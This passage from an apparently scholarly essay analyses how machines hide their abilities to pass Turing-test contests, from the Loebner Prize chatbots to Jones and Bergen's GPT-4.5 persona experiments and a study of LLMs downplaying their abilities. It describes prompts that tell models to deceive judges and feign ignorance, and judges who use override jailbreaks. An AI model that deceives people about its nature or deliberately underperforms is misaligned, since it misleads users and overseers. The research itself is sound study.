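Hayes and Ford base part of their case on what Turing's game would require of a successful machine. It would have to avoid showing "any inhuman talents which it might have". Because the judge must choose between two contestants, it would also have to persuade her that the human was the machine. Hayes and Ford mention a program that won the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on Turing's game that began in 1991. The program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. They thought the trick clever but did not want such tricks to become central to their subject, which they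 wrote would result in "an artificial con artist".

They also explain why a machine would have inhuman talents to hide. A machine that combines the techniques AI researchers have developed will be "both far too good and far too bad" for the game. It will be very fast and superhuman at some things, and strangely inept at others.

The formula shows why these differences don't cancel out. Suppose people get 95% of everyday questions and 10% of hard sums right, while a machine's scores are the other way round. If the judge asks equal numbers of each, people and the machine have the same average score. But each hard sum gives her about 2.0 units of evidence and each everyday question about 2.4, so two questions will usually be enough to tell the machine from a person.

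The builders could disguise the machine, and Hayes and Ford note that Turing had already considered having it pretend to be worse at arithmetic than it is. They call this "a silly business" for anyone who wants to make better machines for people to use, and compare it to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They point out that the most useful programs are often valuable because they are unlike people, and that a truly human-like one would be nearly useless. They say aviation advanced quickly once engineers stopped imitating birds and worked separately on lift, control and the ratio of power to weight.

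French had used a similar comparison in 1990. He imagined an island whose inhabitants know no flying animal except the seagull. They test for flight by watching two radar screens, one tracking a seagull and the other the candidate. The candidate passes only if they cannot tell the two apart, so helicopters and sparrows both fail.

These arguments are convincing about what engineers should aim for. They are weaker as arguments that a machine could pass without being intelligent, because deceiving an alert judge on any subject she likes may itself take a lot of intelligence. Sugawara and Tsugita, drawing on Hayes and Ford, argue that the test forces machines to hide inhuman abilities and rewards them for deceiving the judge, so even a machine that passed reliably might not be intelligent. That may be true, but the mistyped word doesn't show it. Mistyping a word takes almost no intelligence,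 but it also would not have helped the program answer a question about poetry.

Saygin and colleagues are more tolerant of tricks. They prefer to call feigned mistakes deception rather than cheating, since the game is about deception. They argue that arithmetic is a narrow subject and that if a machine passes the test, its builders can then reprogram it to give correct answers. They suggest that Turing may have seen such tricks as a final touch to a program that already handled the important parts of human thought.

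This works for a machine whose disguise is a separate piece of code, like the one that subtracts 100 before printing. It works less well for a machine that is better than people at many things, because each ability may need its own disguise. If the machine learned its mistakes in training, its builders may find nothing to delete.

Hayes and Ford also objected that the imitation game tries to show that there is no difference between a machine and a person, which no experiment can establish, because a cleverer judge might always have found one. This objection applies even to a very well disguised machine. As the table shows, a machine that gets 96% of the sums right where people get 95% will pass any test of reasonable length, but a judge with time for 2,600 sums would probably catch it.

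### Changing the person or the questions

If accuracy counts against a machine because judges compare it with ordinary people, an obvious remedy is to compare it with an expert. A judge who knows that the hidden person does arithmetic for a living will not be surprised by 20 right answers.

Even without an expert, the earlier calculation exaggerates the risk to the machine because it treats everyone as equally careful. If half of all people never get these sums wrong and the other half get 90% right, the average is still 95%, but a randomly chosen person has a 56% chance of a perfect score on 20 sums. A contestant who gets all 20 right is then 64% likely to be a machine, down from 74% in the earlier calculation. Setting more sums can never make the judge more than two-thirds sure that the contestant is a machine, because it may be one of the careful people.

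The judge can still expose the machine by making the sums harder until even the experts start to fail, or by changing the subject. Someone who calculates for a living may be an ordinary speller and know little law, so a machine that excels at everything would stand out unless a panel of experts answered in the human's place.

A human expert can arouse the same suspicion. Hayes and Ford report that some Loebner judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed and informative paragraphs. Hayes and Ford also claim that half the human population would fail the test, since the judge has to call one of the players a machine. That follows only if both players are people. In Turing's game one of them is a machine, and a judge who always identifies it never misjudges the human.

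Giving the human player a calculator would remove most of the penalty for correct sums, as long as the judge knew about it, because correct arithmetic would then be normal for a person. Turing doesn't say whether the man in the game may have one. When he explains digital computers later in the article, he describes a human computer, a person who calculates by following fixed rules, and lets him use a desk machine for additions and multiplications. He adds that this "is not important", although it would be in the imitation game.

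But a calculator helps only with arithmetic. To remove the penalty everywhere, the organisers would have to give the person a tool for every task the machine excels at. If the tools were good enough, the person would be passing on a machine's answers, and the judge would be comparing one machine with another.

What counts as suspicious also changes as machines improve. Hayes and Ford recall that European scholars were astonished when Pascal described a machine that could do arithmetic, which few people could do then. Even during the Second World War, people saw fast mental calculation as a sign of intellectual talent. To a judge who had never heard of calculating machines, a correct sum would have suggested an educated person.

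Finally, if the judge never asks for a sum, the machine isn't penalized for its arithmetic, although fast and faultless prose may still give it away. Saygin and colleagues point out that this gives an honest machine little protection, since a judge can start with a hard sum and identify the machine immediately.

How much a machine's accuracy at arithmetic counts against it depends on how many judges test for it. Imagine an honest machine that is indistinguishable from a person except in arithmetic. Each judge questions it alongside a person, and one judge in five sets a single sum that only 10% of people can do. Those judges identify the machine 95% of the time, while the others guess and are right half the time. Across all games, the judges are right 59% of the time, so the honest machine still meets Turing's forecast that they would be right in no more than 70%. An otherwise identical machine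 that faked mistakes at the human rate would reduce the judges' success to 50%, and would probably win a contest between the two.

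## Hiding ignorance and hiding competence in chatbot and game contests

Contests based on Turing's game, which began in 1991, are a weaker test than they seem of whether judges reward machines for hiding what they can do, because most of the programs that did well in them could do very little. Their builders used excuses, jokes and mistakes to hide what the programs couldn't do.

Suppose a judge asks two programs to add 34957 and 70764, and both give the same reply, that they were always hopeless at maths. The reply hides ignorance if the program has no code for adding numbers, and competence if it can add perfectly. Turing's answer to his critic was about a machine that can add, and only contests between programs that have an ability can show whether concealing it helps them pass as human.

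Contest judges can't look inside the programs, but the transcripts often make it fairly clear what a program was hiding.

### The first Loebner Prize

The first Loebner Prize contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had promised $100,000 for a program that passed an unrestricted Turing test. The best program on the day would win $1,500. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) is a critical account by one of the contest's referees. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, described it more warmly in an article in AI Magazine (1992), published with a transcript of the winning program.

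The organisers were sure that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they made the test easier. Each program or person had a single topic, such as Burgundy wine, and the judges had to stick to it without "trickery or guile". The organisers advertised in a newspaper for judges and chose ten people with no expertise in computing. Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

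Four people were due to compete with six programs, but faulty equipment reduced the number of people to two. Shieber says the organisers also cut each conversation to about seven minutes, but Epstein says the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes. Epstein's figure fits better with his statement that the contest took about three hours.

Overall, the two people ranked above all six programs. The best program, by the computer consultant Joseph Weintraub, came third, and five of the ten judges classed it as human. Two judges classed a program that discussed relationship problems as human, and one was fooled by a program posing as a seven-year-old. In total, judges mistook a program for a person in eight of 60 verdicts, or 13%.

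The transcripts show how little the programs could answer. The program whose topic was dry martinis told a judge it wasn't sure what gin is made of, and it couldn't name any food that goes with a martini. When a judge asked Lori, the program posing as a seven-year-old, about maths, it replied "Acts are the way we make changes", and it gave the same answer when she asked about learning to read. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) quotes this judge's opinion that Lori was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program".

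Shieber asks who could fail to give a seven-year-old the benefit of the doubt. The child's age makes a poor answer more believable, but the program, Lori, would have answered no better if its builders had entered it as an adult.

Weintraub found a better excuse for strange replies by entering his program, PC Therapist III, under the topic "whimsical conversation". Discover (1992) reports that he got the idea for the program while playing with ELIZA in 1986. PC Therapist III replied with stored remarks, with something loosely connected to a word the judge had used, or with the judge's own sentence turned round. When one judge asked whether it made a living by saying unpredictable things, it answered that hope is better than despair and that it wished it could take a little nap. That answer would have been strange in a conversation about Burgundy.

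Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after an earlier program by Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling PARRY from real patients. Critics said this was because real paranoid patients, like PARRY, often ignore questions and change the subject. Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, mocked the result by proposing an unconnected typewriter as a model of a patient who never responds.

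The finesse is to pick a character who isn't expected to give sensible answers. It works however little the program knows, so its success is no evidence of how judges would treat a program that knows a lot. The rules also protected Weintraub's program from the questions most likely to expose it. When Shieber asked him how he would unmask it, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

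### Typing errors and the name "artificial stupidity"

Weintraub's PC Therapist also imitated a human typist. The organisers had argued for months about whether to allow this. Weizenbaum, who sat on the prize committee, was among those who thought it trivial and irrelevant, but the committee left the choice to the programmers. A program could send each reply all at once or letter by letter, with misspellings and backspaces. According to Epstein, only PC Therapist imitated human typing well, and another program did it so badly that the typing alone showed it was a machine.

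Weintraub's program could have printed its stored sentences faster and more accurately than a person could type them, so its typing errors were feigned mistakes, like those Turing suggested in 1952. But the errors hid only a very small ability, since any computer can print a stored sentence quickly and accurately, whether or not it can answer a question.

Shieber complains that the contest "rewards cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". Parrying hides that a program has no answer, while typing errors hide that it types too well. Both were useful to Weintraub, because a judge who forgave the nonsense might still have been suspicious of long, perfect sentences that appeared all at once.

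Later rules reduced the need for programs to imitate a slow typist, since the organisers in effect hid the programs' speed. *Human-Computer Conversation*, an article from the late 1990s, explains that the Loebner competition controlled typing speeds so that programs did not give themselves away by typing too fast.

The typing errors made by Weintraub's program also helped to spread the phrase "artificial stupidity". The Economist used it in 1992 as the headline of an editorial about the program. The editorial asked, "Who needs a computer that can't type?" and argued that there was no practical reason to build a machine that mimics people, since computers are meant to do what people cannot do as well by themselves. Hayes and Ford made much the same complaint three years later. The Economist may not have been the first to use the phrase, since it is an obvious joke.

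Writers have since used the phrase in at least two ways. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003), a feature about Loebner and his contest, says in its introduction that the story has almost everything except smart machines. The headline seems to be a joke about programs that really are stupid. In 2004 Lars Lidén, writing about game design, used the phrase for mistakes that designers put in games on purpose.

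Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, give a definition closer to Lidén's. They call an AI artificially stupid on a task when somebody deliberately limits it to match a human's ability. PC Therapist's typing fits this definition, but its conversation doesn't, because a program that starts below the human level can't be limited to it.

### The woman who knew too much Shakespeare

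The best evidence from 1991 that knowledge can count against a contestant is the case of Cynthia Clay, a writer whose topic was Shakespeare. Seibel reports that the interviewers thought she might be perfect for the part because her knowledge of the subject was encyclopedic. Shieber, Epstein and Discover all say that three of the ten judges took her for a machine, although Seibel says two. At least one judge reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

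The judges made no such mistake about the other person, Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing. They got three of their 20 verdicts on people wrong, or 15%. This is slightly more than the 13% of verdicts in which they mistook a program for a person, though the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much.

Clay's knowledge was suspicious only if a machine was more likely than a person to have it. None of the six programs could have talked about Shakespeare as she did, so a judge who knew this would have treated her knowledge as strong evidence that she was human. The judges who rejected her because of it were imagining a more capable machine than any in the contest.

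This was understandable, because programs with expert knowledge of narrow subjects did exist. Epstein explains that the organisers insisted on ordinary topics because an expert program, on moon rocks for example, would have been too easy to identify as a computer. They expected knowledge to count against a machine, so they excluded the programs that would have had to hide the most. They don't seem to have worried that knowledge might also count against a person.

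Clay's knowledge may not have been the only reason for the mistakes. Her replies reached the judges in bursts, as a computer's might, and she often quoted long passages word for word. The audience watched the same conversations on large screens, and only five of the 77 people who returned forms took her for a machine. They mistook Gozo for a machine at nearly the same rate. Audience members could talk to one another, which may have helped them.

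Even among the judges, the penalty was limited, and Clay still came second overall, ahead of all six programs. A program that held the same conversations and received the same rankings would have won the prize easily without hiding anything it knew about Shakespeare. But Clay did more than state facts. She warned judges that it was bad luck to name *Macbeth*, and heard something "snaky" in the *s* sounds of Lady Macbeth's speeches.

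Clay's expertise may also have helped the programs. The organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals had people behind them, and after the equipment failed there were exactly two. A judge who followed the instructions and called Clay a machine therefore had to call some program a person. Shieber thinks this may explain one or two of the eight mistakes in the programs' favour, and Epstein agreed that it could have forced two of them.

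Judges have since mistaken other people for machines, an error known as the *confederate effect* because the contests call the hidden humans confederates. At the 2003 Loebner contest, two judges rated the hidden man "definitely a machine", and two gave the hidden woman the same rating. We can't tell from the scores whether these people seemed too knowledgeable, too dull or just odd.

The hidden people may also change how they behave. Kabbach points out that the game encourages them to act as they think they should to appear normal. Charles Platt, a journalist and science-fiction writer who won an award in 1994 for being the most convincing human, said he did it by being "moody, irritable, and obnoxious".

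### A thirteen-year-old from Odesa

By the late 1990s, the Loebner contest had dropped its restriction on topics, so a program could no longer rely on a label such as "whimsical conversation" to excuse its poor answers. It could still adopt a persona that excused them. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner, an Australian program, posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and using the web to call for help. The year before, it had narrowly lost to CONVERSE, which expressed strong views about a couple whom Bill Clinton had welcomed to the White House the previous night. CONVERSE's builders evidently thought it would seem more human if it appeared to know the news.

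The most famous chatbot with a persona of this kind is Eugene Goostman, which three programmers began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001. Its persona is a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, with a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. Vladimir Veselov, one of the programmers, chose the age because a boy of 13 is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing".

On 7 June 2014, the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London with 30 judges and five programs. In each five-minute test, a judge talked to a program and a hidden person at the same time. Ten of the 30 judges took the program Eugene Goostman for the human. Kevin Warwick, the organiser, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, relying on the 30% figure that people derive from Turing's forecast.

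Soon afterwards, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has. It said something between two and four, maybe three. When he asked about an ant, he got practically the same answer. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, it said it would have to think about it later.

These answers suggest that Goostman lacked the facts, rather than that it was hiding them to pass as a 13-year-old. A boy of that age knows that a camel has four legs, so the correct answer would have fitted the character. Goostman gave nearly the same reply about two very different animals, which suggests that it had a stock answer for questions about numbers of legs. Its supposed age and nationality helped to excuse its ignorance, but not very well once somebody asked simple questions.

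Goostman's language mistakes are harder to classify. Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that it makes typing mistakes, and that its supposedly poor English makes judges more willing to forgive its grammar and its lack of general knowledge. Its programmers could presumably have stored correctly spelled replies, so deliberate misspellings hide a little competence. But they mainly support the story that Goostman is a foreign boy, which excuses the program's ignorance.

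Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that deliberate mistakes are necessary in a Turing test "to cover up an even greater gap in intelligence". This describes Goostman well, since it is far less capable than a person. But the same article also uses the term "artificial stupidity" for Turing's machine, which makes mistakes to hide that it is better than a person at arithmetic. A small fault can distract a judge from a larger one or make a superhuman ability look ordinary, but Goostman's result is evidence only of the first effect.

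Trazzi and Yampolskiy also claim that deliberately simplistic programs do better in such contests. Their example is A.L.I.C.E., which won the Loebner Prize in 2000, 2001 and 2004 with a very long list of canned answers and no ability to reason. But A.L.I.C.E. wasn't concealing any greater ability, so its wins show that a simple program could beat the other entrants, but not whether a more capable program would have gained by acting simple.

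The share of judges a program fools is also a poor measure of its ability. Weintraub's program fooled half of its judges in 1991, and Goostman fooled a third in 2014. The contests differed in their rules, judges and questions, so the figures can't rank the programs, let alone show how much ability either one hid.

### Characters that miss on purpose

Game designers often have the opposite problem from chatbot builders. The computer running a shooting game tracks everyone's position, so a character it controls can easily have perfect aim. A human player has to find the target on the screen and move a hand to aim.

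Trazzi and Yampolskiy summarise Lidén's advice on making such characters less deadly. A character should move before it fires, so the player has time to notice the fight, and its first shot should miss, so the player learns where the attack is coming from without getting hurt. Lidén also recommends "horrible aim", which lets players think they are dodging bullets. When dozens of enemies surround the player, only two should really attack at any moment. A character also shouldn't go straight to a weapon it has had no chance to see.

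These characters do hide competence, because they would hit the player if the designers removed the rule that makes the first shot miss. But the players know they are fighting a computer, and the designers want them to enjoy the fight. Lidén's advice shows that people deliberately weaken superhuman programs, but not that they do it to make the programs seem human.

BotPrize, a contest held in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, added that second element. Players had to judge whether their opponents were people or programs (bots). In 2012, two bots, UT^2 and MirrorBot, received higher humanness ratings than the average human player.

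UT^2's builders at the University of Texas at Austin developed its fighting style by a process modelled on evolution, keeping the versions that fought well. A bot selected only for killing its opponents would tend to develop perfect aim, which would look inhuman, so the builders made its aim worse when it was moving fast or its target was far away. The bot learned to fight as well as it could within those limits, and the builders could have restored its accuracy by removing them.

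This example is much closer to Turing's machine than Goostman is. The program could easily have had superhuman aim, but its builders limited it because the judges were looking for signs of a machine. That doesn't prove that limiting the aim won the contest. UT^2 also used recordings of human players to help it move around, and MirrorBot copied the movements of the players it met. To measure the effect of aim alone, the organisers would have had to enter the same bot twice, with and without the limits, and compare the ratings.

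The human players' lower ratings suggest that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people play, much as some judges in Boston underestimated what a person could know about Shakespeare. A bot can then seem more human than a person by playing the way the judges expect. But an average rating doesn't show whether people lost marks for playing too well, too badly or just strangely.

### The programs that stayed away

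Of these contests, BotPrize therefore best supports the claim that a capable machine gains by hiding its skill, and the typing errors of 1991 add a little support. Clay's case supports the claim that superior knowledge can look inhuman, at least to some judges. The successes of PC Therapist's whimsy, Lori and Goostman show only that a weak program with a good excuse can fool people for a few minutes.

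The judges in the chatbot contests had no chance to penalise a machine for showing too much knowledge, because no program entered had more knowledge than an ordinary person. Shieber explains that few artificial intelligence researchers took part in 1991 because they thought time spent on winning the prize was time lost to research. Discover reports that the organisers received only a few more applications than the six they accepted.

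The researcher Doug Lenat might have changed this. He was trying to give a computer common sense by supplying it with ten million facts, and he told Discover that if his team ever entered, "we'd expect to win it". He doesn't seem to have considered that a judge might decide his program knew too much about Shakespeare to be human.

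## Language models that pass by seeming less able

Large language models can answer questions on almost any subject, so they have a great deal of knowledge to hide, unlike the programs in the chatbot contests. They also allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can give one model two different sets of instructions and enter both versions in the same test. The instructions don't change what the model learned in training, so both versions are equally capable. If judges take one version for a person more often, the reason must be how it behaves.

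Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran this experiment. They first described it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a test with longer conversations.

### One model, two prompts

The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. A typical conversation had eight messages. A judge who guessed at random would choose the program half the time.

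The study mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and added, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also supplied the rules, recent news and some facts the human players would know, such as how much the study paid.

In the persona prompt, Jones and Bergen also instructed the model to play an introverted 19-year-old who knew about internet culture, used slang and did not have "expansive world knowledge". They chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

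The study also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only the plain prompt, and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. ELIZA was a check on the judges. If they could not identify even ELIZA as a machine, a score of 50% for a language model might only mean that they were not paying attention.

The table gives the share of games in which judges chose the program as the human, over 1,023 games.

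| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Telling GPT-4.5 to play an unremarkable teenager doubled its score and put it well ahead of the people it was competing against. Without that persona, it did not score significantly higher than ELIZA with either group of judges, so it got little credit for the things it could do that ELIZA couldn't.

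The persona worked by telling the model how to pass for human. The plain prompt already asked it to pass, so the persona's effect didn't come from giving it permission to deceive. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen is quoted as thinking that the models can appear human but may be worse at figuring out "what it would take to appear human-like".

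The three-party format makes this test harder to pass than one with a single contestant, because the judge can compare the program with a real person. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people from Prolific and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. When the models used the persona, judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. The models' lead over the human players was smaller than in the five-minute test, and GPT-5's was only borderline statistically significant. The longer test did not include the plain prompt, so it shows that the persona still works over 15 minutes but not how much worse the models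 would do without it.

### Hidden knowledge or teenage manners?

The persona clearly helped, but it is less clear that it helped by hiding what the model could do, because the prompt changed several things at once. A model told to lack world knowledge has to conceal a capability. Using slang doesn't obviously conceal one, since talking like a convincing 19-year-old is itself a skill.

Jones and Bergen asked for short messages under both prompts and delayed the replies by the same rule. The persona's advantage therefore can't come from slower replies or from the request for brevity, though a terse character may have made the messages even shorter.

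To separate the rest, researchers would need four versions of the same model: one with both the teenage manner and the ignorance, one with only the manner, one with only the ignorance, and one with neither. Jones and Bergen tested only the first and the last, but their count of what judges asked allows a rough estimate. The whole persona helped GPT-4.5 by 37 percentage points on average, and judges tested knowledge or reasoning in 12% of games. If feigned ignorance helped only in those games, and by the same 37 points, it would account for about four points of the overall gain. Even if it turned every one of those games from a certain loss into a certain win, it would account for 12 points, or about a third.

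The estimate could be too low, because a model can reveal too much knowledge without being asked. For example, a judge might mention a hobby and get back a tidy paragraph on its history, in a game that counts as small talk. With the same ceiling of 12 points, ignorance could account for most of LLaMa-3.1's total gain, which was only 18 points. For GPT-4.5, though, manner still seems to have contributed more than ignorance.

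Typing habits are harder to classify, because a misspelling made on instruction is both a feigned mistake and part of the teenage manner. The best evidence about misspellings comes from an earlier public test in which each judge talked to one contestant (Jones and Bergen, 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*). For three prompts, Jones and Bergen changed only the number of spelling and grammar mistakes they instructed the model to make.

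In all three cases, the version told to make more mistakes passed more often. The pass rates were 24% against 20%, 39% against 12%, and 50% against 35%. The first gap is small enough to be chance, and the 12% comes from only 16 games. The larger gaps are also less trustworthy than they look, because the website sent more judges to versions that were doing well, and a version that did badly early on by chance got few games in which to recover. Still, this is a direct test of the trick Turing suggested on the radio in 1952, and the results are in the direction he expected.

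The most successful prompt of 2023 also told GPT-4 that it was "pretty bad at math" and not very knowledgeable. Its 2024 successor told the model not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths, and the 2025 persona included a similar instruction. Jones and Bergen developed these prompts by keeping what worked, which suggests that the feigned ignorance at least did no harm. They may have kept it only because it was in the same prompt as the slang.

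Instructions to seem ignorant and careless were not enough by themselves. In 2023, GPT-4 passed in 50% of games with the best prompt, while the weaker GPT-3.5 passed in only 14% of 28 games with the same prompt. This suggests that a model has to be fairly capable to pass as someone less capable. But the evidence is mixed. In a more controlled test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), 54% of judges thought GPT-4 was a person and 50% thought a later version of GPT-3.5 was, a difference that chance could easily explain.

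### What the judges asked

Most judges in the 2025 experiment didn't set hard sums or other questions that a machine might answer too accurately to pass as human. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50% (a game could count under several headings). In 19% they asked directly whether the contestant was human, and in 13% they tested its awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather. They tested knowledge and reasoning in 12%, but that figure includes questions about current events, so sums like Turing's appeared in fewer than 12% of games.

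Questions about logic or maths may work better than their popularity suggests. In the 2024 test, judges who asked them were right 78% of the time. GPT-4's prompt told it to be poor at maths, so judges may have caught it giving answers that were too good or wrong in a strange way. Or the judges who thought to ask about logic may have been better judges in general. In the three-party experiment, undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific judges and were harder to fool, but they also did better with almost every other kind of question.

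The judges with the best record in the three-party games used methods that don't test for superior ability. They typed nonsense or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. A model that obeys the judge and drops its persona reveals that it is a machine, regardless of what it knows.

### The reasons they gave

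A 2023 review of research on brains and neural networks, *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, suggested that ChatGPT might seem inhuman because it replies too quickly and makes too few spelling and grammar mistakes. In three studies, Jones and Bergen asked judges to explain their verdicts, and the answers give some idea of how often such traits matter.

Judges mentioned knowledge fairly seldom. In 2024, 10% of their reasons concerned knowledge or reasoning, including complaints that the contestant knew too little as well as too much. Linguistic style accounted for 43%, and social or emotional qualities, such as a sense of humour, for 24%. The order was the same in 2023, with 35% for style, 27% for social and emotional qualities, and few for knowledge. In the three-party experiment, style led again with 27%, followed by the flow of the conversation with 23%. Many judges had only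 a feeling they could not explain.

"Too few errors" is part of style, and some judges chose a contestant because "they had a typo". In 2024, spelling and grammar mistakes were among the most common reasons for deciding that a contestant was human. But mistakes that are too obvious can look like a machine trying to seem human. In 2023, judges rejected some models because their grammar was too good and others because it was unconvincingly bad. In 2024, the most common complaints about the GPT models included a forced persona and too much informality.

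Judges had little reason to complain about speed, because the researchers slowed the models down. In 2023, the program waited one second, plus 0.3 seconds for each character in the reply, plus a random amount. Jones and Bergen found that judges cited slow replies as a reason for calling a contestant human about equally often for people and for models. In one of the 2024 games, a judge was completely confident that GPT-4 was a person because the judge thought it had taken a while to google Addis Ababa, but the delay depended on the length of the reply.

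These delays are a plain example of artificial stupidity. Every language model in all of these studies had them, so the studies don't show how many judges an instant reply would have alerted. The timer was also cruder than the delay in Turing's dialogue because it ignored the difficulty of the question. "105721" would have arrived about as fast as any other six-character reply, which could still have made a judge who had set a hard sum suspicious.

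The small number of complaints about excessive knowledge also calls for caution, because every GPT model in the 2024 test had instructions not to show too much knowledge. If those instructions worked, few judges would have seen anything to complain about. The three-party experiment is more informative because in 38% of its games the program was a language model with no persona and no instruction to seem ignorant. Judges across the experiment still cited style and conversational flow much more often than knowledge.

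One finding does support the idea that judges can identify machines by their accuracy. When judges in the three-party experiment chose a contestant as the human because it lacked knowledge or had made an error, they were unusually likely to be right. One explained that the contestant "didn't know something that any AI should know". Ignorance, like a wrong sum, is evidence of a person when the judge expects a machine to know the answer. Jones and Bergen say that a modern language model must feign ignorance of things that most people don't know.

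So the clue was good, but few judges used it. To use it, a judge had to steer the conversation to a subject where people and models differ, and small talk about weekends seldom leads there. With judges like these, a model with the right manner might have done nearly as well without hiding its knowledge.

Judges may also learn. The earlier calculation about judges who expect deliberate mistakes suggests that people who know how language models behave should be harder to fool. In 2023, judges who said they knew something about language models were somewhat more accurate, and judges improved as they played more games. Neither effect appeared consistently in the three-party experiment, but its judges got no feedback between rounds, so they couldn't find out when they had mistaken a machine for a person.

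### Too bad to be a machine

In 1991, a program that couldn't answer a question needed an excuse, such as being seven years old. By 2025, failing to answer was sometimes enough to make a program seem human. Jones and Bergen found that many of the judges who gave ELIZA its 23% chose it because it was not what they expected of an AI. One remarked, "I don't think AI would be so rude." In 2023, some judges had thought ELIZA "too bad" to be a current model.

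ELIZA really is as limited as it seems, so it was not hiding anything. Its occasional success shows that judges had come to expect computers to be polite, fluent and well informed, which made a rude and useless reply seem human. Most judges still identified ELIZA, so being bad at conversation does not work well by itself. But the same expectation helps a capable model that acts less capable, because it can be rude or seem ignorant in ways judges associate with people while still following what they say.

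Jones and Bergen deny that the persona models passed through "cheap tricks" such as unusual grammar and slang. They argue that because the judge compares the program with a real person, it has to seem more human than that person, not merely plausible. A model might therefore fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed by tricks alone. ELIZA's score supports this, since a program with little besides tricks wins less than a quarter of its games. The argument shows that GPT-4.5 also needed other abilities, such as keeping up a coherent conversation, but the plain-prompt scores suggest that those abilities weren't enough without the tricks.

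GPT-4.5 even beat the human players, as two bots had in the 2012 BotPrize contest. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each contestant with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, and a model can fit the idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the human players might have done as well if they too had been told to act like introverted 19-year-olds. If they are right, GPT-4.5's 73% partly reflects how convincing the persona was.

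### Playing someone who knows less

We can learn little from these games about whether a persona changes what a model gets right, because the judges asked few questions with right answers. Milička and colleagues tested that more directly in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate* (2024). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play children aged one to six and gave them false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In one kind of task, somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. Very young children tend to say where the object really is.

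Both models gave more correct answers, in more complex language, as the age of the child they were playing went up. GPT-4 followed the development of real children more closely overall, but under some prompts it was too accurate for the small child it was playing. Turing's critic expected this kind of excessive accuracy to give the machine away.

The study tested older models on a well-known kind of task, and their training text probably included descriptions of how children answer at each age. A model could reproduce that pattern without being able to play a child who is bad at something psychologists have written less about. The study shows that the models can answer as if they were less able, but since nobody was trying to unmask them, it doesn't show that they would have fooled a judge.

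### Kabbach's prediction

Kabbach predicted that language models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass the Turing test because they are too correct. The plain-prompt results partly support this prediction. GPT-4o persuaded judges that it was human in only 21% of games, and the two stronger models did so in fewer than 40%, although the Prolific judges could not reliably tell those two from people. The same two models passed when they were given the persona.

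This doesn't refute him, because he accepted that people could train such models to make ordinary mistakes. But he expected that to require new training data, whereas Jones and Bergen needed only a prompt.

The judges' reasons don't fit his explanation very well either. Spelling mattered to them, but they cared at least as much about whether the contestant had a personality or kept dodging questions, and a machine can fail on those points without being too good at anything.

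Kabbach also asked, "who needs machines that make mistakes?" Scammers are one answer. Bergen told UC San Diego that plenty of people would like to use bots to persuade others to hand over their social security numbers. A bot that makes ordinary mistakes is presumably more persuasive than one that writes like an encyclopedia.

His requirement that the mistakes be ones ordinary people make still applies. A model with a persona can easily meet it when the judge asks about its weekend, since "idk" is a normal thing for a 19-year-old to type. It would have to imitate human mistakes much more closely if the judge set 20 sums and looked at which ones it got wrong.

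## What a convincing mistake requires

Turing remarked that a mechanical fault in a machine that gets sums wrong on purpose would probably show up as an "unsuitable decision as to what sort of a mistake to make". Some wrong answers must therefore disguise a machine better than others, and his own wrong sum is a good example.

Someone who adds 34957 and 70764 on paper works from right to left. The table shows what they write in each column, first with every carry and then without the carry from the tens to the hundreds.

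| Column | Digits | Carried in | Total | Written | Written if the carry into the hundreds is missing |
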